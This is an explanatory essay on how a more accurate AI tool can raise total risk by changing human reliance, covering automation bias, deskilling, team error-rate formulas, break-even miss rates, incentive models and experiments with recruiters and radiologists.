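# When Better AI Performance Makes Deployment Riskier Through Changed Human Reliance

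## How people come to rely on AI tools, and the terms used

In many organisations, an AI tool reads a scan, scores a loan application or proposes a code change, and a person decides whether to accept the result. Safety depends on how often the tool is wrong and how often the person notices. Improving the tool can change what the person does, and automation researchers have argued since at least the 1980s that this change can reduce the gain from the improvement, or even outweigh it.

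Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool that reads head scans for signs of bleeding. The tool is wrong on 8 scans in 100. A radiologist checks each scan against the tool's reading and catches six of the eight mistakes, so two affect a patient's treatment. Then the vendor releases a new version that is wrong on only 4 scans in 100. After a few months of finding it hardly ever wrong, the radiologists sign its readings without opening the scans. All four mistakes now get through, twice as many as before. The new version could easily have reduced that number instead. If the radiologists had kept catching three mistakes in four, only one would have got through.

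Can a better tool make the whole system less safe? If so, should a hospital have to review the tool's safety again when a better version arrives? An upgrade here means any change that improves a deployed tool's measured accuracy or its lead time, which is the interval between a warning and the event it warns of. A review trigger is an event or measurement that obliges someone to assess a deployed system's safety again, and few people would think of improved accuracy as one.

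### Trust, reliance and overreliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting, checking, overriding or ignoring an output. A radiologist who signs an AI tool's reading without opening the scan relies on the tool heavily, whether or not she trusts it.

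Trust influences how much people rely on a machine but does not fully determine it. Lee and See point out that operators may trust a machine and still leave it off, because they have no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a tool they distrust. For example, a doctor with forty scans left at the end of a shift may sign off on AI readings that she doubts. A survey showing that staff are sceptical of a tool is therefore weak evidence that they check its output.

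Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI output, or delegating a decision to the AI when that is inappropriate. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who wrongly accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. The paper adds that overreliance may result from too much trust, but also from simple error or a wish to avoid responsibility for the decision.

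People can check a tool less without relying on it too much. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, overtrust when it exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust when it falls short of them. If a tool's error rate halves, some extra trust is warranted, and a hospital that kept checking as intensively as before might be wasting hours its radiologists need elsewhere. Reliance becomes excessive when it grows by more than the improvement justifies, or spreads to tasks on which the tool has not improved. Lee and See use the word "specificity" for how closely trust attaches to a particular part of a system. If a new version is better at finding large bleeds but no better at finding small ones, a radiologist who has heard only that it is "better" may stop checking its results for both.

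### Automation bias and the errors that follow

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the other evidence warrants. For example, a radiologist might see a faint shadow on a scan but report the scan as clear because the tool marked it clear. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act uses the term, and requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.

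The academic definition is narrower than the legal one. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) argues that the term applies only where the person had access to evidence against the automated cue. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if the flight instruments visibly disagree with it, but not if nothing contradicts it. The paper distinguishes two forms of the bias. In the weak form, the person never consults contrary evidence that is within easy reach, as when a radiologist never opens the scan. In the strong form, the person knows of the evidence but defers to the machine anyway, as when a radiologist sees a shadow and still reports a clear scan.

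Weak automation bias is hard to distinguish from complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little because it has seemed to work well. The night radiologist who glances only at the scans the tool has flagged is complacent. Writers distinguish the two terms in different ways, but the distinction matters little when deciding about an upgrade.

Jovchevski and colleagues find two explanations in the empirical literature for why people behave this way. The first is that people use the machine's output to save themselves the effort of looking for evidence. The second is that they believe the machine is more capable than it is. If staff overestimate the tool, telling them its true error rate ought to help. But if they are saving effort, they may know the error rate and still not look, and the hospital would do better to make looking quicker, for example by putting the scan on the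 same screen as the reading.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. A commission error happens when someone follows an automated directive or warning without verifying it, or despite signs that it is wrong. For example, a tool flags a bleed that is not there, and a doctor treats it. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the tool did not detect it. For example, a radiologist who was waiting for a flag overlooks a real bleed that the tool did not pick up. Lee and See describe an omission error on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

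Three rates determine the team error rate, which is the share of final decisions that are wrong. The AI error rate is the share of cases in which the AI output is wrong. The miss rate is the share of those wrong outputs that the human check lets through, and the catch rate is the share it stops. The wrongful override rate is the share of right outputs that a person replaces with a wrong decision. In the invented hospital, the AI error rate fell from 8% to 4% while the miss rate rose from 25% to 100%.

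### Where the idea comes from

This worry predates modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers may see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but still leave him the tasks they cannot think how to automate. His remaining tasks are to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

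Both jobs get harder as the system gets better. Bainbridge held that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time, and that making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy down figures without taking them in. Monitoring is also difficult because the plant uses a computer that does the job better than the operator. The operator cannot follow the computer's decisions as fast as it makes them, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make those decisions, it is unclear what standard of "acceptable" the operator should apply.

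Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual at a time when they are out of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. By this reasoning, a hospital that buys a better scan reader may need to increase its training budget rather than cut it.

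Nearly thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* (2012) found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. It also added new ones. For example, cloud computing had made computing resources so cheap that developers could bypass their companies' procedures, which could make the systems they built less dependable.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined terms for how people respond to the predicament Bainbridge described. Use means voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, which can show up as failures of monitoring or as biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting automation that would have helped, and it is commonly caused by false alarms. These are hard to avoid when the condition being detected is rare. If 1 patient in 1,000 has a condition and a detector wrongly flags 1 healthy patient in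 100, staff will see about ten false alarms for every real case, and many will learn to ignore every alarm. Bainbridge had already reported persistent disuse at an automated plant, where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

In Parasuraman and Riley's last category, abuse, designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who work with it, so that those people's role becomes a by-product of the machine. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. If a hospital responds to a better tool by cutting the time allowed per scan from five minutes to thirty seconds, its radiologists will stop checking the tool's output because the schedule leaves them no time. Jovchevski and colleagues likewise say that errors made under an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias. A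 training course on automation bias would not help these radiologists, because they would still have only thirty seconds per scan.

### From offering information to acting alone

How much a person's inattention matters depends on how much the tool does without them. The usual measure of this is a ten-level scale that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out in 2000. It runs from the person doing everything to the machine deciding and acting without any human input.

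| Level | What the tool does | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The radiologist reads the scan unaided |
| 2 to 4 | Offers all the options, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion | The tool lists possible findings, or proposes one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The report goes out when the radiologist signs it |
| 6 | Acts unless a person stops it within a set time | The report goes out after ten minutes unless the radiologist holds it |
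| 7 to 9 | Acts, then informs a person: always, on request, or only when the system itself selects the case | The report goes out and the radiologist may hear of it afterwards |
| 10 | Acts alone | The report goes out and no radiologist is involved |

The same three researchers pointed out that automation can help with four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it) and that one system can have a different level of automation for each. A scan-reading tool might sort the queue of patients entirely by itself but have no part in choosing their treatment. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing a later review, note that automation bias tends to increase when a tool recommends a specific action rather than only supporting the analysis. According to slides hosted by NASA, more automation brings larger benefits when it performs correctly and larger problems when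 it fails.

A tool's level of automation in use can differ from the level in its manual. On paper, the radiologist who signs without opening the scan is working at level 5, because the tool can't act until she approves. In practice, her approval only delays the tool by a few seconds.

### How a better tool can raise the risk

Accuracy usually helps. Before turning to errors, Skitka notes that aircraft fly safely and doctors reach correct diagnoses because automated aids are generally accurate. When an upgrade does harm, the cause is a change in the people and software around the tool, and three such changes recur in the literature.

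Less checking is the first change to appear. Each correct reading gives the radiologist a little more reason not to check the next one, and serious mistakes may be too rare for her to learn otherwise. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call the resulting gap between actual and warranted reliance "calibration debt", and suspect that it may first come to light in a case with serious consequences. They also argue that a system good enough to earn routine trust may be more dangerous than one that fails obviously, because organisations rarely adopt an obviously broken system at scale. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper is a perspective piece with no new data and no estimate of how common the problem is.

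Deskilling, the loss of the ability to do or judge a task without the tool, takes longer. Bainbridge explained that control-room operators lose skill because physical skills, especially fine timing, deteriorate without use, and because people retrieve knowledge more easily the more often they have used it. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore be inexperienced by the time he has to take over. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Similarly, radiologists who trained before the scan reader arrived can at least remember how to read a scan without it, but those who trained alongside it may never have learned how.

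The third change, often a deliberate one, is a role change, meaning a shift in what an organisation uses the tool for, such as from advising a person to acting unless a person intervenes. The hospital sees the new accuracy figures and lets the tool clear patients for discharge overnight, or the IT department connects its output to the booking system. Kasneci and Kasneci write that when software can act on an output directly, small errors of reasoning or interpretation turn into changes in the world, some of them hard to reverse. A wrong reading that somebody could once have questioned in a report now sends a patient home. The error rate may have fallen as the vendor promised, but each remaining error does more damage.

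People also err in the opposite direction, by rejecting good advice. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes this with the German word *verschlimmbessern*, which means to make something worse by trying to improve it. For example, a highly accurate tool flags a region on a mammogram, but an experienced radiologist sees nothing there and overrules it. The article suggests three reasons: people who are responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, they underestimate how good the system is, and they prefer human judgement to a machine's. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss the same tendency as algorithm aversion, in which people discount or override an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it demonstrably does better than they do.

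In-Mind treats this as the larger danger now that the tools have become so good, which is nearly the opposite of what Kasneci and Kasneci fear. Both can be right about the same department, where radiologists might accept every scan the tool marks clear and dispute every scan it flags. If an upgrade makes the tool right more often, any given override is more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, unless the radiologists become more selective about when they overrule it. Urging them to be more sceptical of every result could then cause more errors than it prevents.

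## Working out whether an upgrade raises or lowers total risk

Radiologists who accept every scan the tool clears cause a different kind of harm from those who dispute every scan it flags. The three rates defined earlier put both harms on the same scale, so anyone with rough figures for a tool and its users can estimate whether an upgrade will help.

### The team error rate

Adding the AI mistakes that slip past the check to the correct outputs that people spoil gives:

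Team error rate = e·m + (1 − e)·o

Here e is the AI error rate, m is the miss rate and o is the wrongful override rate. Suppose a tool misreads 10% of scans, and the radiologists miss 30% of its mistakes and wrongly overturn 2% of its correct readings. Then 3.0% of reports are wrong because the radiologists missed a mistake, and another 1.8% are wrong because they overturned a correct reading, so the team error rate is 4.8%.

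The formula counts every caught mistake as corrected. This is right for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a bleed. When many answers are possible, a radiologist may replace the tool's wrong answer with another wrong one, and m should include those cases too.

A person's unaided skill limits both m and o. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) breaks down people's accuracy with AI advice by who was right beforehand. On a yes-or-no question, a person accepts a wrong output if she was also wrong, or if she was right but switched to the tool's answer. She overturns a correct output only if she was wrong and kept her own answer. So a radiologist who would misread 20% of scans on her own will miss at least 20% of the tool's mistakes, however much she distrusts it, and will overturn at most 20% of its correct readings. This assumes that her mistakes are independent of the tool's. If they tend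 to misread the same scans, she will miss more of its mistakes.

Wrongful overrides, where people reject a correct AI judgement, are easy to overlook but can outweigh all the other effects of an upgrade. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes a lie-detection experiment in which people who saw the predictions of a model with 90% accuracy were right only 76% of the time. They would have had to overturn about 15% of the model's correct judgements to score that low, and more if they caught any of its mistakes.

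Overrides of correct outputs also matter more as a tool improves. A check reduces errors only if the mistakes it catches, e(1 − m), outnumber the correct outputs it overturns, (1 − e)·o. If radiologists miss 30% of the tool's mistakes and the tool is wrong 10% of the time, the check reduces errors as long as o is below 7.8%. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, o must be below 0.7%. The radiologists above, who overturn 2% of correct readings, would reduce errors with the first tool but add them on balance with the second, even if their behaviour stayed the same.

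### The break-even point

Overreliance works through e·m, the share of cases in which a mistake slips through, so it helps to leave overrides out for a moment. Write e₁ and m₁ for the rates before the upgrade, and e₂ and m₂ for the rates after it. More mistakes slip through after the upgrade if e₂·m₂ is larger than e₁·m₁, which is the same as:

m₂/m₁ > e₁/e₂

More errors slip through after an upgrade if the miss rate (m) grows by a larger factor than the AI error rate (e) shrinks. Suppose e falls from 10% to 5% while m rises from 30% to 70%. The tool makes half as many mistakes, but people miss a share 2.3 times as large, so slipped errors rise from 3.0% to 3.5% of cases. If m had risen only to 50%, slipped errors would have fallen to 2.5%.

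Nobody knows the new miss rate, m₂, before the upgrade. But it is easy to calculate that the gain disappears if m₂ rises to m₁·e₁/e₂, and then to ask whether the staff are likely to become that careless. The table shows this break-even miss rate for the same tool, with an old error rate of 10% and an old miss rate of 30%.

| New AI error rate | Miss rate that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|
| 8% | 37.5% |
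| 5% | 60% |
| 4% | 75% |
| 3% | 100% |
| 1% | None |

If an upgrade reduces the tool's error rate only from 10% to 8%, a slight drop in people's attention is enough to cancel the benefit. A large improvement can be safe whatever people do, because m, the share of mistakes they miss, cannot exceed 1. If e₂ is below e₁·m₁, which is 3% here, fewer errors slip through even if nobody checks anything.

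This bound depends on what share of mistakes people missed before the upgrade. A department that used to miss 30% of mistakes is safe once the tool's errors fall below 30% of their old level. One that used to miss only 5% needs errors to fall below 5% of their old level, because it has much more to lose if people stop checking. Where people already miss 90% of mistakes, almost any real upgrade will help.

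Adding overrides back into the calculation can reverse the result. People who check less usually also overturn fewer correct readings. If the loss of vigilance that raised m from 30% to 70% also lowered o from 2% to 0.5%, the team error rate would fall from 4.8% to 4.0%, even though people would miss more of the tool's mistakes.

An upgrade can raise m even when people pay as much attention as before. It may remove the mistakes that were easiest to spot, so people miss a larger share of those that remain. The break-even condition is the same whether m rises for this reason or because attention falls.

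### More cases, worse errors and new uses

The team error rate is per decision, so expected harm is that rate times the number of cases times the average harm per error. If missing a bleed is much worse than treating one that isn't there, the two kinds of error need separate weights before they are added. If we again ignore overrides, an upgrade raises total harm when the number of cases, the miss rate and the harm per error grow by factors whose product is larger than e₁/e₂.

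Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, calculates undetected errors by multiplying the number of outputs by the chance of an error in each and the share of errors that reviewers miss. If a better tool makes half as many mistakes per scan but the hospital runs three times as many scans through it, undetected errors rise by half, even if reviewers miss the same share of errors as before.

Reviewers may not be able to stay as careful when outputs multiply. Naito points out that their hours are limited, so either some outputs go unreviewed or each gets a hastier look. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners with fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Volume can also jump quickly where anyone can submit work. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as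 many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff from the argument because a hospital controls its own caseload, but a hospital loses that protection if it responds to the upgrade by taking on more scans.

A tool that makes more errors because it is used on more scans can still lower total risk. If the extra scans would otherwise have waited a week for a reading, the hospital should compare the tool's errors with the harm of waiting. If radiologists used to read those scans unaided, the hospital should compare the tool's errors with the radiologists' own.

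The bound from the previous section doesn't account for increases in the number of cases or the harm each error does. Suppose e falls from 10% to 2% and everyone stops checking. Slipped errors still fall, from 3% to 2%. But if the hospital also lets the tool discharge patients, and a wrong reading then does twice as much harm, total harm rises by a third. With harm per error doubled, e₂ would have to be below 1.5% to ensure that total harm falls even if nobody checks.

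New uses are even harder to assess because there may be no usable figures. A vendor that tested its tool on adults has not measured e for children, and radiologists who have never used the tool on children have no m₁. The hospital would have to treat that use as a new deployment rather than an upgrade.

### A worker who chooses when to check

To predict how much m will rise, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who checks the AI only when it is worth the effort.

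Each job candidate is either good or bad, and the AI gives each one a score s between 0 and 1. The density of scores is a·s^(a−1) for good candidates and a·(1 − s)^(a−1) for bad ones, where a is the AI's precision. When a is 1, every score is equally likely for both groups, so the AI is useless. As a grows, the scores of good candidates concentrate near 1 and those of bad candidates near 0.

The recruiter sees the score s and uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior, the probability that the candidate is good given that score. If good and bad candidates are equally common, the posterior is s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1)). She can then follow the AI or make the effort to check, which always gives the right answer but lowers her payoff by C. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, so checking is worthwhile only when the chance that the AI is wrong is greater than C, which happens when the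 posterior lies between C and 1 − C.

If C = 0.2, she checks whenever her chance of being wrong would exceed one in five. She rejects candidates without checking if they score below a cut-off t, and accepts them without checking if they score above 1 − t. A candidate who scores t has a posterior probability of 0.2 of being good, so t/(1 − t) = 0.25^(1/(a−1)). Her checks are perfect, so she makes mistakes only on candidates she doesn't check. A good candidate scores below t with probability t^a, and a bad one scores above 1 − t with the same probability, so the team error rate is also t^a.

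| Precision a | AI's own error rate | Share of cases she checks | Share of AI errors she misses | Team error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35% | 90% | 4% | 1.4% |
| 2.5 | 18% | 39% | 24% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 3% | 6% | 39% | 1.2% |

Upgrading the AI from a 35% error rate to 18% halves its errors but triples the team's. With the weak AI, the recruiter doubts almost every score, so she checks nearly everything. With the better one, she finds most scores convincing enough to act on, but many of them still have a 10% or 15% chance of being wrong. Her miss rate rises sixfold, well past the twofold rise that would cancel out the AI's improvement. The next upgrade, from 18% to 3%, is certain to help because the AI then makes mistakes in fewer cases than the 4.3% in which the team was already missing them.

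Dell'Acqua proves that, in general, the team's error rate first rises and then falls as the AI becomes more precise. The team makes no mistakes when the AI is useless, because the recruiter checks everyone, or when the AI is perfect, but it makes some in between. In the worked example, the team's error rate peaks at about 4.4%, when the AI's own error rate is around 20%.

The harmful upgrade leaves the recruiter better off by her own standards, so she isn't being careless. Her error rate goes up by 2.9 percentage points, but she is spared the effort of checking half of the candidates, which matters more than three times as much to her. But the errors may harm other people. If the total harm from a mistake is more than about three and a half times the harm to her, the upgrade does more harm than good overall. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana,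 2025) studies how the law should divide liability when a person's use of an AI prediction may harm third parties.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The U-shape in the team's accuracy depends heavily on the assumption that effort always gives the right answer. Dell'Acqua makes this assumption to keep the mathematics simple, and notes that with imperfect effort the curve would be J-shaped, with accuracy still dipping at first but ending up higher than it started.

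The dip may then cover a different range of upgrades. Suppose the recruiter is wrong one time in ten even when she checks, with everything else unchanged. Checking is less worthwhile, so she checks only when the AI has more than a 30% chance of misleading her. The upgrade from 35% to 18%, which tripled the team's errors before, now cuts them from 13% to 10%. The harm now occurs with weaker tools: the team is wrong 10% of the time with a useless AI, so it would have done better with no AI than with the one that is wrong 35% of the time.

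Real checkers are often much less accurate than the model assumes. In the accompanying experiment, recruiters without any AI were right only 72% of the time. The assumption of perfect effort also rules out wrongful overrides, since a recruiter who checks never replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Dell'Acqua can therefore prove that underrating the AI never hurts, because it only leads to more checking. But the lie-detection experiment suggests that people who underrate a good AI can do a lot of damage.

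*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) gives some support to the rule about when people check. In its experiment, people put in less effort when the AI was confident, but they also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. So a real recruiter may skip the check and still not follow the AI, which Dell'Acqua's recruiter would never do.

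An upgrade can also improve accuracy on cases where people don't rely on the AI. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) models a person who either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem herself, so the AI's mistakes matter only in the cases she accepts. If a new version gets better at the cases she would have solved herself and slightly worse at the ones she accepts, its overall accuracy may go up while the team does worse, even if she works as carefully as before.

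### Workers who judge the tool correctly

Dell'Acqua's recruiter knows exactly how precise the AI is, but Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, consider a worker who doesn't. She has a fixed number of hours to divide among as many projects as she likes. Each project takes some time to set up, and she decides how long to spend reviewing the AI's output.

If she judges the AI correctly, a better one always leads to more successful projects, because she spends less time reviewing each project and completes more of them. If she overestimates it, she cuts her review time too far, and over some range a better AI leads to fewer successes. If she underestimates it, she still benefits from improvements, but more slowly. On this account, the danger comes from overestimating the AI, and an organisation could remove that danger by telling people accurately how good the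 AI is.

Counting successes isn't enough to assess safety, because this model gives a failed project a value of zero and leaves out any harm it does. Suppose the worker has 40 hours a week, each project takes an hour to set up, and an hour of review corrects 63% of the AI's errors. An upgrade lowers the AI's failure rate from 60% to 50%. Even if she judges both versions correctly, she gets the most successes from the new one by not reviewing its work at all. She now completes 40 projects instead of 30. Successes rise from 17 to 20, but failures rise from 13 to 20. An advertising agency might be happy with that, since it can throw away bad copy, but a hospital should not be, because its failures can harm patients.

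Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, also find that better AI normally helps. In their basic model, the AI is dependable, and people who get more help from it make less effort but still produce more. Productivity can fall if people lose skill or if the AI sometimes fails. If an upgrade makes the AI more useful when it works but no less likely to fail, people will make less effort on every task, including those where it fails, and the loss on those tasks can exceed the gain on the rest. A buyer should therefore ask whether an upgrade makes failures rarer or only improves the typical output.

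### The price of keeping people checking

Economists have found reasons to think that as AI improves, it gets harder for an employer to solve the problem by paying people to check. Dell'Acqua traces the underlying idea to Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, who argued in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that AI quality and human effort may be substitutes, meaning that more of one leads to less of the other.

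Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a result that Gérard Cachon and Hamsa Bastani, of the Wharton School, call the human-AI contracting paradox. The pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, because reviewers have to put effort into inspecting outputs that are nearly always right. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

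Suppose a reviewer values the effort of checking a scan at $1, checking catches 70% of the AI's mistakes, and the hospital pays her a bonus for every correct final report. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking makes a correct report 7 percentage points more likely, so she gains from checking only if the bonus is more than about $14. The threshold rises to about $29 if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and to about $143 if it is wrong 1% of the time. At 1%, the hospital must also pay the bonus on almost every scan, because almost every report is correct whether she checks or not.

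If an undetected mistake costs the hospital $10,000 and the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a check is still worth $70 on average and costs only a dollar of effort. But the hospital would have to pay about $143 to get it, so it is better off letting the checking lapse. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a rational organisation in this position may delay adopting the better AI, accept its occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable one because it keeps people engaged.

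In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version, starting from the team error formula without the override term. If the employer pays a fixed reward for each correct result, the expected pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/e. Paying only for randomly audited results doesn't avoid this, because nearly all the audited results are correct too. More complicated schemes may slow the growth, but as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the pay needed rises without limit as the AI's errors approach zero.

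These results assume that people check only when they gain from it, and many radiologists would check carefully without a bonus. Knowledge at Wharton argues that professional norms won't keep people attentive when the AI rarely fails, but gives no data on how quickly those norms weaken. The proofs do show that, as the AI improves, a hospital that rewards staff only for correct reports gives them less and less reason to check, and that any checking that continues after a large upgrade will depend on something other than that reward.

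### Workers who watch each other

All of these models have a single worker. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 workers, each facing a series of tasks. On each task, a worker solves the problem alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or verifies it, and then updates her belief about how good the AI is. She learns how good an answer was only if she verifies it. If she accepts it unchecked, she tends to overestimate it.

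On hard tasks, replacing a poor AI with a good one raised the AI-assisted workers' accuracy from 0.519 to 0.843. Overreliance, which Biswas measures by how often workers accept bad answers unchecked (partly right answers count half), fell from 0.280 to 0.119. In a separate set of runs that varied difficulty and AI quality more finely, it fell from about 0.38 to 0.16. By these measures, the better AI was an improvement.

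Regret, however, rose from 0.167 to 0.441. Regret is the expected payoff a worker gives up by not choosing the best available action, as judged by an adviser who knows the true odds. Biswas attributes the increase to workers deferring too much to the good AI. When their own answer would have been better, workers relied on it only 4.5% of the time with the good AI, compared with 26% with the poor one. Higher regret means that workers were further from making the best use of what they had, not that the upgrade did harm, so it is a reason to improve how they use the tool rather than to reject it.

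Biswas then let workers interact. Sharing experiences of the AI made their opinions more alike but barely changed their overreliance. Seeing colleagues accept answers unchecked greatly increased overreliance, because in this version of the model it makes unchecked use more attractive. In a population with a poor AI and hard tasks, overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51, and the share of tasks on which workers verified the answer fell from 29% to less than 1%.

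These results come from a simulation, which Biswas presents as a way to isolate mechanisms rather than as a forecast. The size of the effect depends on an assumption about how strongly the simulated workers imitate each other. But the AI did not change during that collapse, so if real workers imitate each other even moderately, a miss rate that looks safe a month after an upgrade could later pass the break-even point as more of them stop checking.

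## Estimating how much less people will check a more accurate tool

The break-even miss rate is useful only to someone who can guess whether their own staff will reach it. Only studies that compare tools of different accuracy can show how much the miss rate rises as a tool improves, and there are few of them. Much of the research on overreliance doesn't help because it shows that people often accept wrong AI outputs, which may be as true of a tool's old version as of its new one.

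### How often people accept wrong advice

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer. With no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and people with AI got 9.2% right. In one of the experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while people who could ask the AI declined 3% of the time. The AI groups answered more questions but got fewer right, so some people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

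The researchers chose a model that nearly always got these questions wrong, so that the results could not be explained as sensible delegation to a good tool. This makes the experiments weak evidence about upgrades, and the researchers say nobody has yet tested whether the effect is as large when the advice is usually right. People deferred less when money was at stake. In one experiment, when a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, people asked for the AI's advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and the share they got right rose from 11% to 16%. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* mentions related research at Wharton, in which people accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time.

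Professionals accept wrong advice too. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI tool. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the most experienced group graded 46% correctly and the least experienced 20%. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) describes a similar result for consultants, on a task researchers chose because the AI model did it badly. Consultants who used AI finished faster than those who didn't, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Lijo adds that they may have trusted the AI too much, or may have had little reason to care about a mistake made in an experiment.

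People who resist some wrong advice may still be poor at telling which advice is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), on questions where the model had low confidence, people adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they answered correctly only 29% of the time. A hospital could use figures like these as a first guess at its present miss rate, but not to estimate the rate after an upgrade, because each study used a single tool.

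### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The best-known test of whether a more accurate AI leads to worse decisions is the experiment accompanying Dell'Acqua's model. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job and decide whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

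Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or nearly always. Recruiters with an AI knew how accurate it was. They judged four applications alone and then eight with the AI, learning after each whether they had been right. The results come from the last 32 applications, for which recruiters got no feedback. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who had failed an attention check, which left 5,184 decisions. In the table below, the rows with AI are the averages for recruiters without AI plus Dell'Acqua's estimated effects.

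| AI accuracy | Followed the AI | Right decisions | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 72.3% | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 | 8.1 |

The paper's main conclusion is that recruiters did better with the 75% AI than with the 85% one. But compared with no AI, the share of right decisions rose by 3.1 percentage points with the 75% AI and by 2.1 with the 85% AI, and a gap at least that large would be likely even if the two tools had the same effect (p = 0.52). The groups differ more clearly only on a ten-point score that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. That score rose by 0.29 with the 75% AI and by 0.08 with the 85% AI, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Recruiters can raise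 this score by feeling surer of their right decisions, without making more of them.

The result for time is much stronger, but it doesn't quite fit the paper's title, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer. The weaker AI seems to have given recruiters extra work, perhaps because they had to decide whether to believe it. The number of sections they opened in each application, measured by clicks, did not differ significantly between the two groups.

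Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it, but were right only 74% of the time using their own judgement. Recruiters with the nearly perfect AI went against it in 15% of cases, although Dell'Acqua had told them it was almost always correct. Their larger problem was following good advice too little. Collins concludes that people should not make simple predictions like this at all. This undermines Dell'Acqua's suggestion that organisations may need lower-quality AI, because the best available result came from the better AI with nobody overruling it. The suggestion could still hold where the law requires a human decision, or where people have information that the AI lacks.

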